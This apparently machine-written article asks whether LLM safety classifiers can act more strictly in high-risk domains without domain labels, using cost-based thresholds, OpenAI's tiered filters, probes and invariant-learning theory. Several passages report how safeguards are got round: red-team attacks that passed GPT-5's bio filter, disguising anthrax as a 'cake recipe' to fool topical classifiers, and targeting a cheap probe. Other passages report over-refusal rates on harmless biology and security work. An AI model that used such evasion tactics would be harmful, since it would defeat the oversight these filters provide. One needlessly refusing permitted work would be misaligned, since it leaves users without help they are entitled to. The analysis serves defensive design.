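# Whether safety classifiers can detect high-risk domains without explicit domain labels

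## What would it mean to detect a high-risk domain without a label?

A safety classifier is a model that screens text for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It reads the user's request, the language model's answer, or both, and estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. Safety classifiers are also called filters, guards or guardrails. Developers run them alongside the language model because its own training does not reliably stop it from answering dangerous requests.

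Some safety classifiers receive a label for the subject of the text along with the text itself, so the operator can apply stricter rules to a conversation about biology or medicine than to one about cookery. But such labels are often missing, somebody has to draw up the list of subjects beforehand, and a dangerous question may fall outside the list. A classifier might instead become stricter in high-risk domains using only the structure of the question and the answer, such as whether the user wants numbered steps or whether the answer hedges. No published study seems to have tested a purely structural safety classifier directly. Most of the evidence comes from related work, and how far it applies depends on how "domain", "structure" and "without a label" are defined.

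### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier typically returns a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into an action. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a filter for prompts, the score is an estimated probability of harm. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.03 lets fewer harmful prompts through but raises more false alarms. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a filter for prompts in Bangla, has two thresholds and three actions. It refuses a prompt if the probability that it is unsafe is at least 0.43. It sends a remaining prompt to review as uncertain if even the most likely class has a probability of 0.55 or less, and it allows the rest. A high score need not lead to a block. *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* (Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues, 2025) proposes passing suspicious prompts to a version of the model with extra safety training, while the ordinary model answers everything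 else.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. Suppose a classifier screens 1,100 texts, 100 of them harmful (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose a classifier flags 90 of 100 harmful texts and 50 of 1,000 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful texts it flags, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless texts it flags, is 5%. More than a third of the 140 flagged texts are still harmless, because harmless texts are so much more common. Two classifiers with the same recall can also differ considerably in how often they block harmless texts. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of medical queries, Llama-Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of the harmful queries, but Llama-Guard also blocked 64 benign clinical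 queries, a false positive rate of 6.4%, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma.

Both rates are measured at one threshold. The AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table covers only one threshold, so we cannot compute the AUROC from it. A classifier with a high AUROC can also miss many harmful cases when the false positive rate is kept low. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, to pick out high-stakes conversations. The probes reached a mean AUROC of about 0.92, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the best one caught only 43% of high-stakes cases.

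There is no neutral way to choose the threshold. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two rules. One picks the threshold that maximizes recall minus false positive rate (90% minus 5% in the table). The other sets the threshold at the lowest score that any known harmful example received, so the classifier catches all of those examples. It may still miss harmful texts outside that collection, which are the ones that matter when a new subject appears.

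### Domain, harm category and stakes

A domain is the subject matter of a text, such as medicine, finance or cookery, but the term is used loosely. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, point out that "medical text" covers both research papers and conversations between doctors and patients, and that researchers often equate a domain with the source a text came from. Safety rules have to define domains by subject matter, even though the boundaries between subjects are unclear.

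A harm category is a kind of harm that a safety policy names, such as fraud or self-harm. In *Llama Guard* (2023), an early and widely used classifier, a taxonomy of risks defines the categories, and written guidelines specify what is allowed in each. A category can span several domains, as fraud does in finance, medicine and online dating, so a classifier can learn from harm-category labels without domain labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write harm-category labels for the unsafe part of its training data. Some of these labels do narrow the domain (a weapons category fits only a few), so harm-category labels and domain labels are not fully independent.

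Stakes are how much harm could follow if the model's answer is wrong or misused. Three questions show how domain, harm category and stakes come apart:

- "Why do doctors listen to the lungs?" belongs to medicine, fits no harm category and has low stakes.
- "Which medicine could I slip into someone's drink unnoticed?" belongs to medicine too, but it fits a category for violent crime and its stakes are high.
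- "Will the ice on the village pond hold twenty children?" fits no harm category and no domain that a policy is likely to list. A wrong answer could still kill people.

A filter with uniformly strict rules for medicine would hinder a useful answer to the first question. A filter for harm categories would miss the third, because nobody in it intends harm. McKenzie and colleagues designed their training data to separate stakes from topic. They had GPT-4o write pairs of situations on the same topic, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, across more than forty topics, including medicine and food. In one pair about the environment, both situations involve a teacher and a class. In the high-stakes situation, the pupils find dead fish near a chemical plant that is dumping waste, while in the other they lose interest in the school compost.

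A domain is high-risk if a missed harmful case there is likely to do much more damage than one in ordinary conversation, even though most questions in the domain may be safe. A classifier has emergent domain sensitivity if it treats different domains differently, and appropriately, without ever having received domain labels. A classifier that flagged every mention of a drug would treat medicine differently but not appropriately. To counter this failure, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) includes harmless training prompts that resemble a harmful one in topic, vocabulary or form and differ only in intent.

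### Three groups of structural features

A structural feature is a property of a text that one can describe without naming the text's subject. The candidate features fall into three groups, which differ in how much a machine must understand to extract them.

Surface form is the easiest to extract. It includes imperatives, numbered steps, quantities, sentence length and question marks, all of which a program can count, as well as grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) work with "syntactic templates", which are frequent sequences of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" becomes adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. They acknowledge in a footnote that nobody can fully separate syntax from meaning in practice.

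A classifier needs both the query and the response to judge how they relate, such as whether the model refused, hedged, or volunteered more detail than the user wanted. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of prompts for finding needless refusals, sorts responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which covers any mixture of the two. Its annotators agreed on between 93.8% and 98.4% of responses, depending on the model, so people can judge this relation consistently. Some classifiers now output a separate refusal label, and *RealGuard* (2026) scores several guards on it.

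It is less clear how far refusal counts as structure. In Röttger and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 nearly always refused with the same short sentence, which a simple text match would catch, but other models refused at length and in varied words. A response that only suggests alternatives also counts as a full refusal, and recognising it requires comparing it with the question.

The structure of the stakes covers how severe the possible harm is, whether anyone can reverse it, and who would suffer it. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, show what extracting such features involves. A language model imagines that an assistant has answered the prompt helpfully. It lists the people and groups the answer might affect, then the actions that might harm or benefit each of them, then the effects of each action. Every effect gets a likelihood, an extent (from minor to major) and a mark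 for whether it is immediate. A formula adds the effects up into a harmfulness score:

$$H = \sum_{e} d(e)\, a(e)\, p(e)\, x(e)\, t(e)$$

The sum runs over every effect $e$ of every action on every person or group. The weights $a$, $p$, $x$ and $t$ stand for the kind of action behind the effect, its likelihood, its extent and its immediacy, and $d$ holds the discounts for delayed effects and for benefits, which count against harm. Words such as "likely", "major" and "immediate" apply equally to a poisoning and to a collapsing bridge, so in that sense the features don't depend on subject matter. But this group is only loosely structural. The question about pond ice doesn't mention drowning, so a model has to infer that effect from the question's meaning. The formula also relies on harm categories, since 16 of its 28 adjustable parameters are weights for categories of harmful action such as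 self-harm and privacy. When Li and colleagues fitted the weights to 500 labelled prompts, minor effects counted for almost nothing and all larger extents counted the same, so the fitted formula made little use of severity.

### Where the labels are missing

"Without labels" can refer to training, to use or to evaluation.

Even without domain labels, the choice of training examples can still give a classifier information about domains. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on stakes labels alone, but a list of topics guided the writing of the training texts, so the texts covered a range of subjects by design. Training a classifier on texts without that range would be a harder and perhaps more realistic test.

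A classifier that runs without labels receives only the text. This condition is much weaker than having no labels in training, because a classifier could meet it after learning from thousands of examples marked "medicine" and "law".

Without domain labels in the evaluation, the only result is an average over all test cases, which cannot show whether the classifier treats medicine differently from cookery. Aharoni and Goldberg found that language models trained without domain labels still place sentences from the same domain close together. With five clusters, BERT-base grouped about 88% of 10,000 sentences with the right domain, but calculating that figure required knowing the true domain of every sentence. Similarly, a claim that a safety classifier has emergent sensitivity to domains means that it receives no domain labels in training or use, and testing that claim still requires labels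 for the test cases.

### Words or structure alone

A classifier that receives no domain label may still be able to infer the domain from the text's vocabulary. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz et al., 2025) gave four generative language models questions on mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities, and recorded their internal states before the first word of the answer. The states separated by domain, and the separation largely survived further training on specific tasks in the two models checked for this. None of the models was a safety classifier. It is reasonable to expect a safety classifier built from a language model to represent domains in a similar way, but it may not use that information in its verdicts.

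To make a classifier rely only on structure, one has to remove the words that reveal the topic. *POSNoise* (Halvani and Graner, 2020) does this for a different purpose, to stop programs that compare writing styles from relying on topic. It keeps function words, punctuation and verbs with little meaning of their own, such as "give" and "take". It replaces other nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with a symbol for the part of speech, and digits with a symbol for a number.

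Even a structural classifier may pick up some information about the domain. Shaib and colleagues trained models on facts from several domains, giving each domain its own sentence template. The largest model scored 0.94 when facts came in their usual template and 0.40 when the template came from another domain, because it had learned to use sentence form as a cue to the subject. If medical questions in a training set tend to share a form, a structural classifier could learn that form as a substitute for a medical label, and it would fail on medical questions phrased differently.

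### A dose and a recipe

"How many milligrams of ibuprofen should I take for a headache?" and "How many grams of flour should I take for a pancake?" have the same sentence form, and neither fits a harm category. The first question is riskier because too much ibuprofen can injure someone, while too much flour only ruins the pancake.

A classifier with access to the words can tell the two questions apart. "Ibuprofen" and "headache" point to medicine, and if training rewarded caution on medical questions, the first question gets the higher score. But if the training labels mark both questions as harmless, as a policy about misuse would, training doesn't push their scores apart. Short text can also be misclassified because it contains few words to go on. The sentences that Aharoni and Goldberg's clusters misplaced were short, about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with an average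 of 20, and many contained numbers. "What is Avonex?", a question about a medicine, was grouped with film subtitles. Current models probably do better than BERT, which is old, but they may still struggle with dose questions, which are often short and full of numbers.

To leave a classifier with only structure, Halvani and Graner's method would turn both questions into roughly "How many NOUN of NOUN should I take for a NOUN?" The two inputs would then be identical and get the same score, so any threshold would flag both or neither. Keeping the units would help distinguish them, since milligrams suggest medicine and grams suggest a kitchen, but units are vocabulary, so the classifier would no longer be relying on structure alone.

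Seeing the model's response as well could help a structural classifier. A careful model would probably answer the dose question with a daily maximum and advice to ask a pharmacist, and the recipe question with just a number, so the hedging would distinguish the two exchanges. But the classifier would then rely on the caution of the model it is supposed to check. If the model answers both questions with just a number, the classifier loses this signal in the case that most needs a filter, because the drug dose may be wrong and comes with no advice.

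A system that estimates stakes as Li and colleagues do could tell the questions apart without any rule about medicine, by listing liver or kidney damage for one and a heavy pancake for the other. It might do equally well with the pond ice. But it needs the original wording. It can't list effects for the masked question, because the missing nouns could be tablets or flour.

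## Why treat some domains more strictly, and how do labelled systems do it?

A filter should be stricter with the ibuprofen question than with the flour question. How much stricter depends on how much more damage a harmful answer would do.

### How costs set the threshold

Suppose a classifier gives the correct probability $p$ that a text is harmful. Flagging a harmless text costs $c_{\text{false}}$, for instance because a user goes without an answer. Letting a harmful text through costs $c_{\text{miss}}$, and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the text then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$. Flagging is cheaper when $p\,c_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}$, which rearranges to

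$$p > \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so we can set $c_{\text{false}}$ to 1. Take a text with a 5% chance of harm in each of two domains (the costs are invented):

| | Ordinary domain | High-risk domain |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss | 9 | 99 |
| Threshold | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Expected cost of flagging the text | 0.95 | 0.95 |
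| Expected cost of letting it through | 0.45 | 4.95 |

The operator should let the text through in the ordinary domain and flag it in the high-risk one, even though the chance of harm is the same in both.

The rule doesn't lead to a stricter threshold in every domain that sounds dangerous, because blocking a vaccine researcher may do more harm than blocking someone who wants a limerick. If the harm from a false alarm in the high-risk domain is 10 instead of 1, the threshold there rises to 10/109, or about 0.09, almost the same as in the ordinary domain.

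With a domain label, a program can look up the right threshold for each text. Without one, every text faces the same threshold, and the score itself has to carry the difference in costs. If the common threshold is 0.5, a score that leads to the right decisions is

$$s = \frac{p\,c_{\text{miss}}}{p\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}}$$

because it exceeds 0.5 exactly when flagging is cheaper. The text with a 5% chance of harm would need a score of about 0.32 in the ordinary domain and 0.84 in the high-risk one. Such scores are no longer probabilities of harm. A developer could train a classifier to produce them by counting each harmful example 99 times in the high-risk domain and nine times in the ordinary one. But then somebody has to know which domain each training example belongs to, so the labels have only moved from use to training.

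Developers with domain labels can account for mistakes being more harmful in some domains without building that difference into the score. They can give each category its own threshold, send texts on certain topics to a more careful check, or build a separate classifier for one kind of danger.

### A threshold for each category

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) built small classifiers around seven harm categories. They formed these categories by grouping the 12 hazards in AILuminate, a public safety standard from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. For example, they put violence and weapons under "physical harm", and specialised advice under a broader category, "harmful advice", which covers medicine, law and finance.

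Llama Guard 3, a later version of Llama Guard with 8 billion parameters, then labelled about 97,000 prompts with these categories, and the small classifiers learned to reproduce its labels. Most of these classifiers return seven separate scores for a prompt. Each category has its own threshold, 0.5 by default. If no score passes its threshold, the verdict is "safe". Otherwise it is "unsafe", followed by the codes and scores of the categories whose scores passed.

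An operator who thinks missing a weapons prompt is 99 times as bad as a false alarm could lower the threshold for physical harm to 0.01 and leave the other six alone, without retraining anything. A threshold of 0.5 everywhere is right only if a miss is as bad as a false alarm in every domain, from defamation to weapons. Cruz Filho and colleagues implemented tuning for separate thresholds but turned it off for all their results, leaving every threshold at 0.5, because the data they would have used for tuning contained no harmless prompts. Lower thresholds would have improved detection on that data without any visible increase in false alarms. Their results therefore can't show how much separate thresholds would help.

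They did weight each category differently in training, counting positive examples more heavily in rarer categories, by up to a factor of 12. When they removed these weights from one small network, its recall on harmful prompts fell from 49% to 26% and its false positive rate from 17% to 9%. The weights made up for scarce examples and did not reflect the damage a miss would do, and the comparison rests on one training run per setting. Still, it suggests that training weights can move scores far enough to change many decisions, an effect that a classifier without labels would need.

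At the common threshold, Llama Guard 3 caught 73.6% of the harmful prompts in the test data and blocked 4.8% of the harmless ones. The small classifiers for which Cruz Filho and colleagues report the same measures caught between 71% and 77% of the harmful prompts. Recall varied widely between categories and was only about 14% for harmful advice. The models mostly marked such prompts as safe or assigned them to "illicit acts".

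Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the definition of the category, because the failure appeared in networks with 4 million parameters as well as in their 8-billion-parameter teacher, Llama Guard 3. The category includes advice on committing an illegal act, so it overlaps with the category for the act itself, and they propose narrowing it. The definition may well be part of the problem, but the shared failure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The small classifiers all learned from Llama Guard 3's labels, so they would reproduce its mistakes however well the category was defined. A classifier trained on independent labels would be a better test.

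Even a well-defined advice category would apply one threshold to medicine, law and finance, although a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a wrong tax deadline. A separate classifier for each field could avoid this, but someone would have to decide which one should check each text.

### A topic check before a slower monitor

OpenAI uses domain labels to decide which texts to inspect more closely. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the model's release, describes a filter with two tiers. A fast topical classifier determines whether the content is about biology. Only content that is about biology goes on to a slower reasoning model, which classifies the response using a taxonomy of biological threats and determines whether the user may see it. The filter covers users' messages, calls to external tools and the model's final output.

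The taxonomy dates from the release of ChatGPT agent a month earlier, for which OpenAI worked out with biosecurity experts how someone might use a model to make a weapon. Its most important parts are:

- biological weaponization, which has hardly any legitimate use, such as help with evading the screening of DNA orders;
- high-risk dual-use biology, which is practical help with designing, modifying or growing an agent that can replicate itself, and which may also serve vaccine research;
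- low-risk dual-use biology, meaning general explanations that wouldn't enable anyone to carry out laboratory work.

A topic label alone would put all of these in the same category as homework on photosynthesis. OpenAI's design uses the label only to select which content gets the careful check, and uses the taxonomy to determine what to block.

OpenAI published test results for both tiers, with precision (the share of flagged texts that the classifier was right to flag) alongside recall:

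| | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Tell biology from other conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Tell dangerous biology from other biology, on hard cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

About a quarter of the conversations that the topical classifier flagged were not about biology. These mistakes do little harm because they only lead to a second check. A false alarm from the reasoning monitor blocks an answer, and about a third of its flags were false alarms. OpenAI built the monitor's test set from borderline cases and from attacks that an earlier version had missed, so the share of false alarms in ordinary use could be quite different. OpenAI also says that it favoured recall over precision, and that the filter will sometimes block safe uses.

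The reasoning monitor only checks texts that the topical classifier flags, so misses add up across the two tiers. If both recall figures held for the same dangerous texts, the system would catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80% of them. This is only a rough illustration, because the figures come from different test sets and dangerous biology may be easier or harder to recognise as biology than the average biology conversation. But the whole filter's recall on dangerous texts can't exceed the topical classifier's, however good the reasoning monitor is.

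Attacks on the full system give a somewhat better picture. Participants on Gray Swan, a platform for testing defences, submitted 277 successful attacks out of more than 28,000 attempts to get bioweapons help from GPT-5. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples, found that the monitor would have blocked 58, and attributed the other two to grading mistakes. However, the UK's AI Security Institute, which had privileged information about the safeguards, found one attack that evaded every layer.

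OpenAI had extended this design by the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the topical tier screens for cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. It combines several classifiers, some of which use the model's internal activations as input, and passes a text to the next tier if any of them flags it. The topical tier therefore misses a dangerous text only if every classifier misses it, but the classifiers' false alarms add up. The monitor in the next tier is a model trained to apply a written policy.

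A further set of activation classifiers runs while the model writes its answer. OpenAI introduced these with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, two earlier models, and described them as "focused on sensitive domains". If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text sent to the user while a separate check examines it, and then the answer either continues or ends. OpenAI uses this only for higher-risk cases, and it must retrain and retune the classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ.

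### A classifier for one danger

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has built classifiers that look for a single kind of danger. Its concern is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the biological part, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained classifiers on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons. Claude models wrote all the prompts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A program then transformed them, for instance into other languages, ciphers or known attack templates.

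In use, the resulting classifier receives only the prompt, without a domain label. But the label is present in every training example, since "harmful" here means "harmful biology". Part of the harmless test data came from OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that often look harmful but are mostly unrelated to weapons of this kind, and the classifier is supposed to let them pass. Its developers chose the domain in which it is strict, so it is not an example of emergent sensitivity.

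Training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts also makes the scores too high if harmful prompts are rarer in real use. Suppose a score of 0.5 means that a prompt is equally typical of both halves of the training data. If only one prompt in a thousand is harmful in real use, the probability that this prompt is harmful is 0.001, well below even the strict threshold of 0.01. An operator has to correct the scores for the rarity of harmful prompts before applying the cost rule.

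Cunningham and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the computing cost of screening prompts. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter every prompt for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised computing costs by about 25%. Their cheapest alternative was a probe on activations that the guarded model already computes. The probe scores every token in the prompt, keeps a running average in which the newest token counts for half, and takes the highest value the average reaches, so a short dangerous passage in a long document still stands out. It performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model and added almost no computing cost.

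A probe can also decide which prompts an expensive classifier should check. The cost per harmless prompt is then

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the probe and the expensive classifier, and $f$ is the fraction of harmless prompts that the probe passes on. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the expensive classifier and passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the total is 5.1% of the cost of checking everything. With the best cheap classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues cut the cost to less than a tenth with no significant loss of performance. The combination sometimes did slightly better than the expensive classifier alone, probably because the two made different mistakes and the cheap one removed some false alarms.

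This is encouraging for monitoring a domain strictly with little compute, but the test attacks targeted other classifiers. Someone who knew about the probe could write prompts that it scores as harmless, and those prompts would never reach the more compute-intensive classifier. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests with attackers who target the probe directly.

### Harmless questions in strict domains

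If the threshold for a domain falls from 0.10 to 0.01, the filter starts to flag texts with a 2% chance of harm, and 98 in 100 of those are harmless. These false positives mostly affect people who work in the domain.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards switched on. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests that went unanswered also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. These figures include both refusals by the model and blocks by the filter. In OpenAI's own test of the models without filters, the refusal rate for harmless biology requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%, so training the model to refuse probably explains part of the increase SecureBio found.

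Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose one biology request in a thousand is harmful (an invented figure). Out of a million requests, Astra would stop about 167 more harmful ones than GPT-5.6 Sol and leave about 37,000 more harmless ones unanswered, or roughly 220 for each additional harmful request stopped. By the cost rule, the trade is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 220 times as bad as a false alarm. That condition seems easy to meet for help with a pandemic virus, but it would be much harder to meet for most questions about medicine.

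The policy deliberately blocks some requests for help with legitimate science. OpenAI's examples include troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus and improving a method for growing a toxin. A better classifier wouldn't help these researchers, because a vaccine laboratory and someone building a weapon can send the same request. OpenAI instead lets organisations apply for access under looser rules, after checking who they are and what they want to do. Approved organisations still can't get the most dangerous kinds of help.

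The corresponding programme for cybersecurity gives an idea of how much legitimate work the standard rules prevent. OpenAI tested Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a vulnerability is real. The model completed 2.4% of the tasks under the standard rules and 92% under the rules for approved defenders.

### The case for and against labels

Such exceptions are one of the best arguments for labels. OpenAI can loosen the rules on biology for a vaccine laboratory without changing those on cybersecurity, because its system treats the two separately. If a classifier gave one score for all domains, an operator could only raise or lower the threshold for all of them at once.

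Labels also make decisions easier to check. When a filter returns "physical harm, 0.83", a reviewer can compare the text with the written definition of that category. OpenAI uses one taxonomy to train the model, run the filter and find accounts for human review, so all three follow the same rules. OpenAI says that a blocked response in biology also triggers an automated review. Cruz Filho and colleagues found the failure on harmful advice only because they broke their results down by category, though labels in the test data are enough for that.

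The main weakness of labels is that somebody has to think of the domain first. OpenAI's filter for GPT-5 checked only for biology, and OpenAI added cybersecurity later. Cruz Filho and colleagues left out elections because that part of the standard was still unstable. They also dropped 441 test prompts that fitted none of their seven categories, so missing any of those couldn't lower the reported recall. All three kinds of system would let the question about the pond ice through without a closer look.

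The strict rules for a listed domain apply only if the conversation is labelled correctly, so a system that relies on topic labels is most vulnerable to users who have a reason to hide the topic. In their instructions to some of their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues warn that a user may write "cake recipe" and mean anthrax. A topical classifier that reads those words literally would label the conversation as cookery, and the strict rules for biology would not apply.

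## How differently can a classifier treat two domains when nothing tells it which is which?

A classifier that sees only structure must give the masked questions about ibuprofen and flour the same score. It could still be stricter with medicine on average if the structures it flags are more common in medical questions than in cooking questions. How much stricter it can be depends on how much the mix of structures differs between the two domains.

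### The limit on flag rates

Suppose every question is a step-by-step request, an open question or a request for an opinion, and the classifier sees only which of the three it is (the figures are invented):

| | Medicine | Cookery | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step request | 50% | 60% | −10 |
| Open question | 40% | 30% | +10 |
| Request for an opinion | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) describes it as the largest gap that any yes-or-no test can produce between the shares of "yes" results for items from the two distributions. A safety classifier with a fixed threshold is such a test, so its flag rates in two domains can't differ by more than the distance between the domains' distributions.

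The proof is short. Let $P_M(s)$ and $P_C(s)$ be the shares of medical and cookery texts with structure $s$, and let $f(s)$ be the probability that the classifier flags a text with that structure. Because the classifier sees nothing else, $f(s)$ is the same in both domains. The difference between the flag rates $F_M$ and $F_C$ is then

$$F_M - F_C = \sum_s f(s)\,[P_M(s) - P_C(s)] \;\le \sum_{s:\,P_M(s) > P_C(s)} [P_M(s) - P_C(s)] = d_{TV}$$

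Since $f(s)$ lies between 0 and 1, the difference is largest if the classifier flags every structure that is more common in medicine and nothing else. Swapping the domains gives the same limit in the other direction.

In the table, only open questions are more common in medicine than in cookery, so the distance is 0.10 and the flag rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. To reach that limit, the classifier would have to flag every open question, which is 40% of medical questions and 30% of cookery questions. If it flagged a random tenth of the open questions instead, the rates would be 4% and 3%. A classifier that tended to flag step-by-step requests, which seems a more natural choice, would flag cookery questions more often than medical ones.

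Such a small distance leaves little room for different thresholds. Suppose medicine needs a threshold of 0.01 and cookery one of 0.10, both domains are equally common, and each structure is equally likely to be harmful in either. A structural classifier then does best with a threshold of about 0.02 for all three structures, which is too lenient for medicine and much too strict for cookery.

A developer could estimate the distance for real data by training a domain classifier on the structural features. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) relates the distance to the lowest balanced error (the average of the two groups' error rates) that any classifier can achieve when predicting the group. The distance is one minus twice that error. In the example, the best rule guesses medicine for open questions and cookery for everything else. It misclassifies 60% of the medical questions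 and 30% of the cookery questions, so the balanced error is 45% and the distance is again 0.10. A poorly trained domain classifier would make the distance look smaller than it is.

These results come from research on fairness, where the groups are groups of people and a small distance is desirable. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that every classifier treats two groups alike exactly when the distance between their features is zero. A safety classifier meant to be stricter in one domain instead needs a large distance between the domains' features.

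### The limit on recall

A flag rate covers both harmful and harmless texts. The same proof applies to recall if $P_M$ and $P_C$ cover only the harmful texts in each domain. Suppose harmful medical requests are 70% step-by-step, 25% open and 5% about opinions, while harmful cookery requests are 75% step-by-step, 20% open and 5% about opinions. The distance between $P_M$ and $P_C$ is then 0.05, so recall in the two domains can differ by at most 5 points. An operator could not make the classifier catch 95% of the harmful cases in medicine and only 80% in cookery.

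This distance has to be calculated separately because harmful texts are too rare to affect the overall distance much. If 1% of the texts in each domain are harmful, they add at most 0.01 to the overall distance, even if their structures are completely different in the two domains.

A small distance between harmful texts can also guarantee that a classifier works in a domain where it was never tested. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful cases in the domains where a developer has tested it. If harmful cases in an unlisted domain are at a distance of 0.05 from the tested ones, the classifier must catch at least 85% of them, even without a label for that domain. But the distance is hard to know, since a developer may not have any harmful cases from a domain that nobody thought of.

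### What vocabulary adds

Structure can stand in for domain only as far as it correlates with domain, as the sentence templates did in Shaib and colleagues' experiment.

Adding features never reduces the distance, because a classifier can ignore them. Suppose that 60% of medical questions name a drug or an illness and 2% of cookery questions do. A classifier that flags every question containing such a name would flag medical questions 58 percentage points more often than cookery questions, so the distance is at least 0.58. With the full text, the distance is probably close to 1 for most pairs of domains, because the words usually make the subject clear.

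The limit therefore hardly restricts an ordinary safety classifier, which reads the words. But even a classifier that can tell domains apart may learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right label in the training data for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. For example, "synthesise" might be associated with harm in chemistry questions but not in questions about electronic music.

### Two explanations for the same data

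Researchers on invariant learning try to train models that avoid shortcuts. They divide the training data into environments, which are sets of examples collected under different conditions, such as photographs from different places. A feature is invariant if it has the same relation to the label in every environment, and spurious if that relation changes. For a safety classifier, the environments could be domains. The methods that established the field in the 2010s find invariant features by comparing environments, so they need to know which environment each example came from.

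Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that nobody can do this in general from pooled inputs and labels alone. Their two-feature example carries over to safety (the numbers are theirs, the features are invented). Half of the training texts are harmful. One feature is that the user asks for steps, and the other is that the user hides what the answer is for. A feature agrees with the label if it is present in a harmful text or absent from a harmless one. Two accounts of the data are possible:

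| | Domain A | Domain B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First account* | | | |
| Asking for steps agrees with the label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Hiding the purpose agrees with the label | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| *Second account* | | | |
| Asking for steps agrees with the label | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Hiding the purpose agrees with the label | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The invariant feature is asking for steps in the first account and hiding the purpose in the second. The pooled data are still identical, including the share of texts in which both features agree with the label (63.75%). A learning algorithm that receives only pooled data must therefore produce the same classifier in both cases, so it fails in at least one. If the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time in a new domain, a classifier that relies on it is wrong 90% of the time there. With domain labels, the first two columns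 would show which feature is stable.

The theorem extends this to almost any data. It assumes that the invariant features $X_v$ and some independent noise produce the label $Y$, and that the input is a reversible mixture of $X_v$ and the spurious features $X_s$. For any pooled distribution of this kind, there is another choice of invariant features that includes some of the spurious ones and gives exactly the same distribution. In the simplest case the proof just swaps the two:

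$$P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid X_s, Y) = P(X_v, X_s, Y)$$

The left-hand side describes a process that draws the spurious features $X_s$ first, then the label from them, and then the features that used to be invariant. The label now depends directly on $X_s$, so $X_s$ is invariant. More data wouldn't help tell the two processes apart, because both produce the same data.

Lin and colleagues also tested the example on images of handwritten digits in two colours. In one dataset the shape of the digit was invariant, and in the other the colour was. The spurious feature agreed with the label in only 10% of the test images, whereas guessing would be right for 50%.

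| Test accuracy | Environment labels | Shape invariant | Colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers environments | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only the method with environment labels did well on both. The theorem still allows a method without labels to succeed on a real dataset. EIIL matched the labelled method when shape was invariant, but only because its built-in assumption happened to be right.

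### Less than a label

Something weaker than an environment label can be enough. Lin and colleagues use an extra variable $Z$, such as the time or place at which someone recorded an example, and search for a way of dividing the data by $Z$ that exposes unstable features. $Z$ has to meet two conditions:

- Once the invariant features are known, no grouping by $Z$ gives further information about the label. In symbols, $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$, where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty and $\rho$ assigns examples to groups.
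- For every spurious feature, at least one grouping by $Z$ changes its relation to the label.

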